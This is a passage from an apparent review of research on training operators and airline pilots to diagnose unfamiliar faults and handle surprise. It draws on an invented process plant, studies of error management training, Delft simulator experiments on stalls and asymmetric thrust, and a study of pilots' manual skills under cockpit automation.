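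Most of this research studies how people retain a response they already know. For example, *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019) combined refresher training with social stress, which brings the test closer to a real emergency, but the task was still a standard operating procedure that people had already learned.

### Eight faults in a small plant

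An invented plant illustrates what diagnosis training has to achieve. A pump pushes liquid through a flow meter and a steam heater into a vessel, which drains by gravity through an outlet valve. The operator can see the feed flow, the temperature just after the heater, the level in the vessel and the outflow.

Trainees practise six faults until they can name each one at a glance. Two more faults appear only in the final test. The table gives the readings a few minutes after each fault begins.

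| Fault | Feed flow | Temperature | Level | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump slows down | low | high | low | low |
| Pump runs too fast | high | low | high | high |
| Steam supply weakens | normal | low | normal | normal |
| Steam valve sticks too far open | normal | high | normal | normal |
| Outlet valve sticks partly shut | normal | normal | high | low |
| Outlet valve sticks too far open | normal | normal | low | high |
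| **New:** pipe leaks between the temperature gauge and the vessel | normal | normal | low | low |
| **New:** flow meter reads too low | low | normal | normal | normal |

Each of the six practised faults has its own pattern, so a trainee can pass by memorising the patterns. This rule-based response, called symptom matching, is fast and works on all six faults, but it fails on the leak, which trainees have not practised.

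The leak matches none of the six patterns. A trainee looking for the closest one might notice the low level and low outflow and blame the pump, since a slow pump is the only practised fault that lowers both. Speeding up the pump would force more hot liquid out through the leak. Counting matching gauges works no better, because an outlet valve stuck partly shut and one stuck too far open each match three gauges out of four but need opposite corrections.

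Another trainee has learned a general strategy, which is to follow the liquid through the plant, compare what enters each part with what leaves it, and reject any explanation that conflicts with a reading. The feed flow is normal, so the usual amount of liquid is entering. A smaller flow would get hotter in the heater, but the temperature is normal, so the usual amount is passing through there too. The level and the outflow are both low, so liquid must be escaping after the temperature gauge, from either the pipe or the vessel.

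The faulty flow meter is misleading in a different way. Only one practised fault produces a low feed reading, so someone matching symptoms would again blame the pump. But if the flow had really dropped, the temperature would have risen and the level would have fallen. Neither has happened, so the meter is probably wrong and the pump is fine. The Perth pilots needed the same kind of check when their airspeed indicator gave a false reading.

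Both new faults are related novel failures because the trained strategy covers them. The strategy would not help with an unrelated novel failure, such as a contaminant that ruins the product while all four gauges read normal.

On the six practised faults, the two trainees could get identical scores. Only the new faults separate them.

### Whether it helps to know how the system works

The general strategy depends on knowing how the parts of the plant connect. The experiments suggest that trainers should teach operators only some kinds of knowledge about how the system works.

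Kieras and Bovair (1983) studied people learning to operate a simple device in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*. Kieras summarises the results in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. Understanding how the device worked helped people because they could infer the exact steps for operating it from that knowledge. Information about the system's overall function or the principles behind it was not important.

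Kieras tested this explanation with a computer model that predicted longer pauses between control actions when a step required more inference. The detailed timings from the experiment supported the model's predictions. This is evidence that people were working out the steps, rather than just finding the task more interesting because of the extra explanation.

In the invented plant, the useful fact is that the heater comes after the flow meter and before the vessel. A lecture on the physics of heat would add little unless it also taught trainees that this heater makes a smaller flow hotter. Courses on "theory" can differ greatly in whether they teach such facts about the plant, so two sound experiments on teaching theory could produce different results.

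Diagnosing a broken device is harder than operating a working one, though, because a fault may change how the parts behave, and the description people learned is of the working device. *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control* (Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, 2007) came closer to testing this, using the Cabin Air Management System, a complex computer simulation with several levels of control. Two groups trained for six hours, one mainly on how the system worked and the other mainly on procedures. Both then ran the system for three hours and dealt with familiar and unfamiliar faults, with loud noise during the middle hour to add stress.

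Later researchers cite this experiment as support for teaching system knowledge to people who will face novel problems. They also warn that such training is mentally demanding and can be too much for novices without enough ability or experience. Some therefore suggest teaching beginners heuristics, or rules of thumb for narrowing down a fault, such as "compare what goes in with what comes out." Unlike a procedure for a known fault, a heuristic tells the operator how to search without assuming what the fault is.

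An obvious next experiment would compare a group that learns how the plant works, a group that also learns heuristic rules for diagnosing faults, and a group that learns neither. All three should practise the same faults for the same total time, so that extra practice could not explain any difference. A trainee who can draw the plant from memory may still check the gauges in no particular order, because knowing how a system works is a separate ability from knowing how to search for a fault.

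Diagnosis is also hard to observe. Duncan and Shepherd (1975), in *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels*, developed a simulator for teaching people to identify failures from panel readings. They pointed out that the usual ways of finding out which readings people use, such as asking them to think aloud, force them to report one thing at a time. Someone who recognises a whole pattern at once may then seem to be reasoning step by step. It is safer to judge the training by whether people can diagnose new faults than by how well they describe their reasoning.

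Duncan and Shepherd also found the signals in this task harder to simulate faithfully than the operator's responses. A trainee needs little equipment to name a fault, but the readings in a simplified plant have to change together as they would in a real one. If they do not, trainees may learn clues that exist only in the simulator.

### Why mixed practice can feel worse and work better

If trainees in the invented plant practise each fault ten times, the simplest schedule is to finish all ten pump failures, then move on to the steam supply, and so on. Scores rise quickly, but by the third pump failure the trainees already know what the fault is, so they practise only correcting it, not diagnosing it.

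Interleaved practice shuffles the faults, so trainees have to work out each time which one has occurred. Variable practice also changes the details, such as how severe the fault is or how full the vessel was at the start. Trainees progress more slowly and make more mistakes, partly because they cannot carry an answer over from the last exercise. But they have to compare faults and learn which readings stay informative when other conditions change, which gives them a better chance of diagnosing a case they have not seen.

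Teams can vary their practice too. *Knowledge training versus process training* describes an experiment in which three-person teams controlled a simulated unmanned aircraft. Some teams had to coordinate in one rigid way, some faced disruptions that forced them to coordinate in different ways, and some had members learn each other's roles. The researchers tested the teams again eight to eleven weeks later, which was sensible because results from the last day of training could overstate the benefit of a rigid routine.

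Performance at the end of training can easily mislead trainers about how much people will retain. In a 1979 study by Bahrick, which Arthur and colleagues discuss, people with previous training had better long-term retention than people without it, although both groups performed equally well at the end of training. Arthur and colleagues also cite Schmidt and Bjork, who criticised researchers and teachers for treating learning and retention as separate subjects. An instructor who drops every exercise that lowers scores during training may be dropping the most useful ones.

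Mixed practice is a poor starting point for trainees who cannot yet perform the basic actions. A pilot who does not know how to recover from a stall should learn the recovery first and practice it among other problems later. It is unclear how much variation is best, or whether variation within a small set of faults helps trainees handle faults outside it. The next section covers an experiment with airline pilots that tests part of this.

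### Training that encourages errors

In error management training, people are told to explore a task, make errors and learn from them. Error-avoidant training, the conventional approach, guides them so they make as few errors as possible. Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants.

Error management training outperformed the comparison training by 0.44 standard deviations overall. The advantage was smaller during training and rose to 0.56 on tests afterwards. It was 0.80 on new tasks that differed in structure from the training tasks, which was larger than on tasks that resembled them. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.80 means that the average person from error management training would score higher than about 79 percent of the comparison group. Keith and Frese found that exploring and being encouraged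 to make errors both contributed to the advantage.

In an experiment in Keith's dissertation, *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, people in error-avoidant training performed better while they were learning, but people in error management training performed better on novel tasks. Cognitive ability predicted performance on the novel tasks only in the error-avoidant group. This suggests that people given conventional, error-avoidant training rely more on their general ability when they face tasks they have not practised.

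Ability is worth measuring in any such experiment, because some people will solve a new problem no matter how they trained. Frank and Kluge (2017) gave people a new problem in a simulated process-control task and examined the effects of general mental ability and memory.

The result on new tasks is the most encouraging laboratory evidence that training can prepare people for more than rehearsed failures. However, in most research on error management training, people learned to use software. *Self-regulation in error management training* (Keith and Frese, 2005), for instance, studied 55 student volunteers learning a computer program. Software users can usually try something, see what happens and undo it, but an operator facing a real fault may get only one attempt, and a wrong action can make the fault worse.

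New software tasks also resemble related novel failures more than unrelated ones, because the principles people learned about the program still apply. And the participants know a new task is coming, so they do not have to notice in the middle of a quiet shift that something they trusted has stopped working.

Two later studies took the method beyond individuals learning software. *Team Error Management Training* (Gray, 2019) trained 97 teams of three people and found that the training made teams more efficient when they had to adapt. *The interaction of drill and practice and error training with individual differences* (Kluge, Ritzmann and colleagues) compared error training with repeated drill on a simulated process-control task. The 38 participants trained for five hours and took a 70-minute transfer test nine weeks later. The delay makes this a tougher test than a same-day one, but with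 about 19 people per method, the study could reliably detect only a large difference.

Drill makes sense for an action that must be immediate and is nearly always right, such as lowering the nose in a stall. Errors are more useful in diagnosis exercises, where a trainee who mistakes a leak for a pump fault can watch the leak get worse and work out which reading should have ruled out the pump.

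## Simulator experiments on surprise and upset recovery

Flight simulator experiments with working pilots are closer to a real emergency than laboratory tasks with students. Researchers have used these experiments to measure how much worse pilots perform when a failure surprises them, and to compare ways of training pilots for such surprises.

### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes the experiment, in which the pilots faced emergencies that pilots practise in training, both in the familiar form and in an unexpected one.

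Later researchers disagree about the results of the experiment by Casner's team. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) cites it as evidence that surprised pilots respond more slowly and struggle to apply learned procedures. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* (Peng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) cites it as finding no significant difference in performance. Casner's team also did not report checking how surprised the pilots were, so the experiment does not settle how much harm surprise does.

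Landman and colleagues taught twenty airline pilots, with about 7,000 flying hours on average, the FAA's stall-recovery steps and had them practise recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. Each pilot then faced one further stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and the researchers varied which came first.

In the expected version, pilots knew they would stall when they reached a landmark. In the surprise version, the researchers led pilots to believe that a new part of the experiment, about illusions of movement, had begun. They asked the pilots to look down at a scale beside the throttles and rate how sick they felt. While the pilots were looking down, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and the trim, which holds the nose at a chosen angle, moved to push the nose up.

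This deception worked, with pilots rating their surprise on a scale from 0 to 10 at 1.4 in the expected stall and 8.4 in the unexpected one. Their startle ratings rose less, from 1.2 to 4.3. The researchers used the simulator's recordings to check whether each pilot had followed four parts of the recovery procedure.

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it, expected stall | Pilots who did it, surprise stall |
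|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push the nose down before levelling the wings | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down promptly and far enough, without pulling up too soon | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of these criteria when surprised, and none met more. The largest drop was in pushing the nose down first, the action that ends a stall.

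The consequences were milder than one might expect from the table. Every pilot recovered, none came close to a critical safety limit, and the average height loss rose only from 1,508 feet to 1,693. Some of the difference may come from distraction. Surprised pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, partly because they were looking elsewhere. In this simulator, one wing drops if the stall continues, so a pilot who responds late sees a steeper bank and has more reason to level the wings first.

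The pilots were not fully proficient, since only half met the third criterion even when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues accept that more thorough training might have kept surprise from impairing the recovery.

The pilots had practised stalls in the same simulator earlier in the session, yet when surprised, many left out steps they could perform when warned. If these results hold for ordinary airline pilots, the FAA's stall checks, which involve no surprise, overstate how well pilots would follow the procedure in an unexpected stall.

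Landman and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by the FAA's Jeff Schroeder as further evidence that surprised pilots have trouble with learned procedures. Its results are harder to interpret because, as they note, he had no comparison condition without surprise. The experiment was meant to compare ways of modelling a stall in a simulator, according to *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*. Schroeder told the Flight Safety Foundation that 40 Boeing 747 line pilots took part in one portion of it.

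None of these experiments tested a remedy. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that hers showed the danger of ignoring surprise, and that it was still unclear how to train pilots for it.

### Half an hour of unpredictable practice

Landman's team at Delft University of Technology then tested a remedy in an experiment described in TU Delft's article on unpredictable training. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with two propellers that was largely unfamiliar to them. They had to learn to handle asymmetric thrust, which occurs when one engine produces more power than the other.

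If the right engine fails, the left one swings the nose to the right. It also rolls the aircraft to the right, because air from the working propeller adds lift to the left wing only. The pilot counters the swing with the rudder and the roll with the ailerons, which are hinged panels on the wings. These controls depend on the air flowing over them, so they weaken as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots in this aircraft, they can no longer overcome the pull of one engine at high power.

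Adding power at low speed can therefore cause a loss of control, even though this is a natural response to flying too slowly. A pilot can avoid the problem by landing faster than usual, or by descending more steeply with little power. Reducing power on the good engine also helps, because it makes the thrust less uneven.

Every pilot flew 14 practice runs, which took about 30 minutes in total. Six were takeoffs with an engine failure, four were low passes over the runway with a rudder failure, and four were low passes with an engine failure.

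Ten pilots received predictable training. Before each new exercise, the instructor told them what would fail and how to respond. They finished all the runs of one kind before starting the next, and the runs were mostly repetitions in which the same engine failed at the same moment in the same wind.

The other ten had unpredictable practice and were told only that something would go wrong. After the first run of each pair, the instructor explained what had failed and what to do, and they then tried a different version of the same failure. The researchers mixed the kinds of failure, changed the timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft affected, and added turbulence and poor visibility to some runs. This training combined the interleaved and variable practice of the learning experiments with the withholding of information.

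As in those experiments, the harder practice looked worse at first. The unpredictable group took longer to name a rudder failure throughout, and longer to name an engine failure in the first set of low passes.

The main test took place later the same day at a different airport, with trees beyond a short runway and a moderate crosswind. During takeoff, the right engine faded to 40 percent power. The left engine then lost some power for three seconds, and the researchers told the pilot that both engines were unreliable but usable. They included this dip so that pilots would feel free to adjust the two throttles separately. As the pilot turned to fly back past the runway, the rudder lost most of its effect.

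The pilots had practised the two main failures separately, but never together or followed by a landing. The test was therefore new to them but related to their training, and they could solve it by working out how slowing down would affect their control of the aircraft.

| Result in the related test | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
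| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Time with helpfully unequal throttles after the rudder failed | 46% | 18% |
| How easy the events were to understand (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |

Even with groups this small, if the kind of practice made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as nine landings to two, in either direction, only about once in 180 experiments. The groups also differed in how they used the throttle. Three pilots in the predictable group added power as they lost control of the roll, which is the mistake the principle warns against.

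The difference between the groups remained statistically significant without three pilots in the unpredictable group who had lost roll control during practice. That experience alone might have taught them to be wary of low speed. Better hand-flying doesn't explain the difference, because the groups performed alike in a separate crosswind landing test before and after practice.

The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear whether surprise itself contributed. For instance, pilots in the unpredictable group had to speed up halfway through each low pass, which may have shown them directly how speed affects control. Isolating the effect of surprise would require a third group that had the same varied runs but knew before each one what would fail.

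The unpredictable group also had no clear advantage in naming the faults. It named the rudder failure in 11 seconds on average, compared with 24 for the predictable group, but the difference was not significant, and only 12 of the 20 pilots named the failure correctly. The group's advantage was clearer in understanding how the damaged aircraft would behave and flying it accordingly.

### A learned principle or a general skill

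Before the main test, every pilot faced a surprise unrelated to asymmetric thrust. From takeoff, the airspeed indicator read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. A pilot could discover this by noticing that the falling airspeed reading did not match the aircraft's pitch, climb rate, ground speed or response to the controls.

No measure differed significantly between the groups, although the unpredictable group should have done better here too if unpredictable practice builds a general skill at handling surprise. On average, the unpredictable group identified the problem in 118 seconds and the predictable group in 136. The unpredictable group was slightly less surprised and found the event slightly harder to understand, while startle ratings were identical.

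Together, the two tests indicate that varied practice helped pilots learn how thrust, speed and control affect each other, and that they used this knowledge in a situation they had not practised. Varied practice showed no clear advantage where that knowledge did not apply.

However, this result does not rule out an advantage. The unpredictable group's recognition time was 17.9 seconds shorter, with a standard error (a measure of how much chance could shift the difference) of about 15.4 seconds. With nine usable times in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval is 17.9 ± 2.12 × 15.4 seconds, so the results are compatible with the unpredictable group being anywhere from about 51 seconds faster to 15 seconds slower.

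A 51-second advantage would matter a great deal to a pilot whose airspeed was wrong. But with ten people in each group, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. The difference in this test was about 0.55 standard deviations, which would take more than 50 pilots in each group to detect with the same reliability.

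The unrelated test has another weakness as a measure of general skill, because airlines train pilots for unreliable airspeed. Although the failure was unrelated to the half-hour of practice, some pilots may have recognised it from their airline training, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect. A better test would use a failure that neither the practice session nor the pilots' earlier training had covered.

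The pilots also took both tests right after practising, and the researchers acknowledged having no evidence of long-term effects. Nobody knows whether nine of the ten would still have landed on the runway six months later. The researchers had not trained either group to a set standard, so the predictable group might have caught up with a little more practice.

The result gives airlines a good reason to vary their exercises. Doing so need not add training time, since both groups flew for the same time. The result is weaker evidence that surprising pilots often will prepare them for anything. What an exercise teaches about the aircraft probably matters as much as whether it surprises the pilot.

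### A procedure for the first moments

A different approach gives pilots something to do whenever they are startled or surprised, whatever the cause. EASA warns in a study of startle and surprise that pilots may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind. Older decision-making aids don't help much at that moment because they begin with a diagnosis, which a shocked pilot may be unable to make.

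Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a four-step procedure called COOL:

1. **Calm down.** Take a deep breath, sit up, relax the shoulders and hands, and notice how hard you are pushing on the controls.
2. **Observe.** Call out the basic readings, such as pitch, speed and altitude, and what the aircraft is doing, before trying to explain it.
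3. **Outline.** Work out what makes sense and what doesn't, then state a diagnosis. If the cause is unclear, describe the behaviour instead.
4. **Lead.** Choose a plan and carry it out, which may include testing how the aircraft responds.

Twelve airline pilots learned the procedure in a ten-minute briefing and practised it in five flights. Another twelve flew the same five flights without the procedure. Both groups heard a briefing on startle and surprise, so both had some idea of what was coming. All the pilots then flew four test flights alone in the simulated Seneca.

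In one test, a flap on the left wing failed to extend, which made the aircraft roll. In another, a bird strike set off a false stall warning. The third used the slowly failing airspeed indicator from the earlier experiment. In the fourth, heavy cargo broke loose after takeoff and slid towards the tail with a loud scrape, pitching the nose up violently. Only the cargo shift is not covered in pilot training.

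The researchers set criteria for three parts of the task and calculated what share of them each pilot met.

| Average share of criteria met | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis | 50% | 50% |
| Decisions | 60% | 34% |

Pilots with the procedure made better decisions. For example, more of them left the flaps alone after the flaps had caused trouble, or gave themselves extra room before landing. But they were worse at the immediate job of keeping the aircraft under control. In the faulty-flap scenario, eight of the 12 stopped the roll before it became excessive, compared with all 12 pilots in the comparison group.

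The drawback seems to come partly from starting the procedure too early. The instructors had told pilots to fly the aircraft first and use COOL afterwards, and the pilots had agreed. Yet in the cargo test, five of the eight pilots whose recordings could be used to check this began calling out readings before they had recovered, one of them while the aircraft was stalling. The pilots knew the experiment was testing the procedure, which may have made them too keen to use it.

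Diagnosis did not improve. In each of the four tests, the same number of pilots in both groups met the criterion, and in the cargo test, none did. Twenty-one of the 24 pilots blamed the cargo problem on the elevator (the control surface that moves the nose up and down) or its trim. The other three, all of whom had learned COOL, said they did not know the cause. That is better than a wrong diagnosis, but three pilots are too few to credit the procedure for it.

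Decisions could improve even though diagnosis did not, because the researchers chose decisions that were sensible whether or not the pilot had found the cause. A pilot who knows only that lowering the flaps made the nose rise can climb higher before lowering them again. In the cargo test, five of 11 pilots with the procedure flew higher than instructed, compared with one of 11 without it. These numbers are too small to rely on, but they are the closest these experiments come to evidence of pilots better handling a failure they had neither practised nor understood.

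The false stall warning shows the same principle. The right response is to lower the nose first, as if the stall were real, and only then consider whether the alarm is false, because a pilot may otherwise dismiss a genuine warning, as the Perth captain did. Twenty-one of the 24 pilots lowered the nose, and 22 eventually recognised the alarm as false.

Pilots liked COOL and used all four steps in about 90 percent of the tests. This is weak evidence that it works, because people can like a procedure that slows them down. Their anxiety ratings were somewhat higher than the comparison group's, though not significantly. Several pilots thought COOL had too many items for a real emergency and valued the first two steps most.

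Landman and colleagues suggest shortening the procedure, putting "fly the aircraft" first, and letting the second pilot call out the readings. They also mention an idea from Mike Gillen, a United Airlines captain, to combine the observation step with a return to a stable flight path and known settings. The Flight Safety Foundation (2017) reported that Gillen concluded from his own research that targeted training could improve how crews perform at the start of an emergency.

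Several similar procedures exist, but Landman and colleagues knew of no earlier peer-reviewed test of any of them. In one trial, pilots rated a procedure 8.3 out of 10 on average, but their task was to carry it out properly, and nobody measured whether it improved their decisions. An airline that adopts one of these procedures should test when pilots start it as well as whether they remember it.

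### Flying into the stall or starting inside it

In the FAA's full-stall exercise, pilots delay recovery after the stall warning. Some instructors worry that this teaches pilots to ignore alarms, which would be negative transfer. Others think pilots can easily tell an exercise from a real flight and need to experience how a stall develops.

In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested this question with 40 airline pilots. The FAA published an earlier, longer report on the same experiment, *Negative transfer of training*, in 2022.

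Twenty pilots slowed the aircraft themselves, ignored the warnings and recovered at a set point. The other 20 started with the simulator paused. The instructor told them what stage the stall had reached and let them look at the instruments, then they had to recover as soon as the simulation started. Both groups practised at three stages, from an early low-speed alert to a bank of 45 degrees, at both low and high altitude.

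All the pilots then had to recover from an unexpected stall. A gust struck while they were looking away to change an autopilot setting. Those who had practised flying past the alarms were no slower to push the nose down, taking 2.4 seconds on average compared with 2.5 for the frozen-start group. This result did not support the main fear about the training.

There were hints of other differences. Pilots who had flown into the stalls pushed down less hard, reaching an average minimum of 0.50 g compared with 0.39 g for the others. The figure is 1 g in level flight and falls as the pilot pushes the nose down. It is unclear which response is better, because a firm push can save height but may also be a sign of startle. The pilots who had flown into the stalls also did somewhat better at telling real stalls from false ones in a separate test, though this difference narrowly missed significance.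 They felt more time pressure in the unexpected stall, perhaps because they had always set the pace in practice.

The journal article concludes too confidently that experiencing how a stall develops improves performance. The researchers measured many things and found few differences, some of which could easily be due to chance. The direct comparison of how hard the two groups pushed in the final test was not significant (p = 0.07).

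Both groups improved on nearly every measure of recovery. However, there was no untrained group to compare them with, so some of the improvement may come from having taken a stall test before.

The 2022 report recommends both letting pilots fly into a stall, so they learn its signs, and handing them unknown, surprising situations, so they learn to respond quickly. This is sensible even if the experiment doesn't prove it, because pilots practise different parts of the task in each exercise. A pilot who always starts from a frozen screen, already knowing it is a stall, gets no practice in noticing one.

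### Startle, urgency and spare attention

Two recent experiments measured how people react to unexpected events but did not compare ways of training them. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. Twenty-six pilots each flew eight short flights in the Delft simulator. One flight included a lightning strike, which was startling but not very surprising in a thunderstorm. In another, the main display quietly went blank, which was surprising but hardly startling.

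Meanwhile, the pilots listened to a stream of spoken numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. If an event used up their attention, their answers should slow down. After each flight, they rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

Each extra point of startle went with answers that were 49 milliseconds slower, after allowing for differences between pilots and flights. Surprise had no significant effect. These results do not necessarily contradict the view that surprise is the larger problem, because the experiment measured only the 28 seconds after each event and tested attention to a side task, not whether pilots understood what had happened. A wrong explanation can cause harm many minutes later, as it did at Perth.

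The effect of startle was also small compared with the effect of flying a damaged aircraft. Even a pilot whose startle rating rose from the bottom of the scale to the top would answer only about 200 milliseconds more slowly. In the engine-failure flight, answers were 257 milliseconds slower than in a normal takeoff, and accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points. Workload may contribute as much as startle when a takeover goes badly.

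More experienced pilots slowed down less. Chen and colleagues suggest that well-practised skills leave pilots with more spare attention, which would be a good reason for regular manual practice. The experiment cannot confirm this, since no one was assigned to practise and experienced pilots may differ in other ways.

Peng and colleagues studied urgency by testing inexperienced trainee pilots with about 240 flying hours. In a single-engine simulator, 27 trainees faced a failed display, which left them time to think, and a stall, which did not. In a twin-engine simulator, 25 trainees faced a failed display, an engine failure and a normal flight.

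The researchers measured how far the aircraft strayed from its assigned heading, altitude and speed. In the single-engine aircraft, this error was slightly larger in the stall than with the failed display (0.073 versus 0.064). In the twin-engine aircraft, it was nearly five times as large with a failed engine as with a failed display (0.194 versus 0.040). The error with the failed display was no larger than in a normal flight.

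Peng and colleagues conclude that familiarity protects trainees from the effects of urgent events, because the trainees knew the single-engine aircraft better. But the two experiments used different trainees, aircraft and flight tasks, and compared a stall with an engine failure. Any of these could explain the contrast.

The error score is also a poor measure of skill in an emergency. Recovering from a stall means deliberately giving up height, and a failed engine disturbs the aircraft whatever the pilot does, so a correct response can still score badly. In the single-engine aircraft, anxiety ratings were nearly identical after the stall (33.44) and after the failed display (33.48), although urgency raised anxiety there according to the paper's abstract. Urgency did raise anxiety in the twin-engine aircraft.

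Trainees flew well without the failed display because the fault was obvious and a backup instrument gave them the information they needed. This result offers only limited reassurance, since a display that keeps working but gives a wrong reading is harder to deal with than one that goes blank.

### What a simulator cannot show

Chen and colleagues expect real emergencies to startle pilots more than their simulator did, because the pilots knew they were in no danger. In the 2017 stall experiment, surprise did not significantly raise the pilots' anxiety, so the experiment provides little evidence about surprise combined with fear. Severe stress could make an unpractised problem much harder to reason through. It could also favour heavily drilled responses, which would make predictable practice look better than it did at Delft.

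Most of the tests also left out the switch from monitoring automation to flying by hand. The pilots in the unpredictable-practice and COOL experiments flew the Seneca by hand from takeoff, so they already had a feel for how it was behaving when something failed. An airline pilot may have been watching an autopilot for hours before having to take over. Pilots were also tested alone, whereas an airliner has a second pilot who can spot a mistake or share the work. The experiments are therefore a better measure of how people cope with surprise than of their overall ability to take over.

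The volunteers were probably also more alert than pilots on an ordinary flight, because they had come to a research simulator and expected something to go wrong, even when they did not know what. A two-hour session can hardly reproduce the surprise of a failure after months of uneventful flying.

The lack of delayed tests is easier to fix. None of the training experiments here included a test weeks or months later, although airlines need training to last until the next session and often beyond it. An airline could compare two kinds of practice in one year's training, then test the pilots without warning at the start of the next year's, before any briefing. This would also solve the problem of small groups, because a large airline trains far more than 20 pilots a year.

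Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and time and money cannot solve that problem. Researchers can use a failure that is new to the pilot, even one invented by people who had no part in the training, but someone still has to think of it first. Anyone who had thought to program the combination of faults at Perth into a simulator could have warned the crew about it or changed the design.

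## What happens to unaided skill when automation replaces practice

Regulators encourage airline pilots to fly by hand between simulator sessions, but this practice may do little for their ability to notice a failure or work out what is wrong. To find out which skills need protecting, researchers measure unaided performance, which is how well people do a task without automation or AI tools. They have tested airline pilots and, more recently, doctors and programmers who use AI.

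### Airline pilots with the automation turned off

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours and switched off different systems to see how well the pilots could still do each system's job themselves. In this aircraft, the autopilot moves the controls, and the flight director shows a pilot flying by hand which way to move them. A flight management computer follows the route from one waypoint to the next, and an alerting system announces instrument failures.

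The pilots had about 17,800 flying hours on average, and all had learned to fly and navigate without these aids. Eleven said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two said the same of the flight director. None practised navigating without the computer. In the simulator, a second 747 pilot working for the researchers did what each pilot asked but offered no advice.

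The pilots controlled the aircraft well by hand in most phases of flight. The table shows the total number of assignments from which they strayed by more than 10 knots in speed, by more than 300 feet in altitude, or off the scale of the course indicator.

| Phase of flight | Errors by hand, with flight director | Errors by hand, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 16 of 144 (11%) | 13 of 144 (9%) |
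| Approach | 0 of 128 (0%) | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| Missed approach | 3 of 64 (5%) | 15 of 64 (23%) |

Pilots struggled mainly in the missed approach, the busy few minutes when they abandon a landing and climb away. Without the flight director, they made 15 errors there, 12 of them in speed. The article's text reverses this comparison, but its advice to practise flying without the flight director fits the figures in its table.

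To test navigation, the researchers had pilots follow a route using radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment, and 15 of the 16 reached the beacon without difficulty. They made mistakes about where they were and what came next. Four pilots failed to start a descent to an altitude they had read from the chart and said aloud. Seven missed or misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no significant errors.

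Pilots made errors on 27 of 160 navigation tasks (17 percent), compared with 34 of 336 assignments (10 percent) when hand flying without the flight director. This gap is smaller than one might expect from the article's conclusion that manual control was largely intact while cognitive skills were not. But the navigation errors could be much larger. Pilots who missed an altitude while navigating by beacon were off by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with 732 feet for those who missed one while hand flying the arrival without the flight director.

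Few airline pilots will ever need to navigate by beacon, so losing that skill may not matter much. Losing track of the aircraft's position and the next step matters more, because a pilot who has just taken over from automation needs to know both.

### Noticing a fault and resolving it

The researchers also turned off the alerting system without telling the pilots, then introduced three instrument faults. The pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, the heading indicator gave a wrong direction, and a blockage made every airspeed reading false.

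| Out of 16 pilots | Altimeter fault | Heading fault | Airspeed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, even without an alert. Fewer compared the suspect instrument with a working one, though this takes only a glance across the cockpit. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude.

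Diagnosing the fault correctly was not enough to keep the aircraft safe. Fifteen pilots worked out that the airspeed reading was unreliable, but 15 also followed it until the stall warning sounded. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Research that measures only whether people can name a fault would miss this weakness.

Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, which would explain why it did not transfer. A comparison this small could easily miss a real benefit, but the result does not support the idea that occasional practice with known faults is enough.

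In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) call aviation the "best-established template" for how automation affects skills, and cite this experiment. The study is small for such a strong claim. The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. The pilots had also done more hand flying than beacon navigation in recent years, so unequal practice could explain part of the difference in performance between the two.

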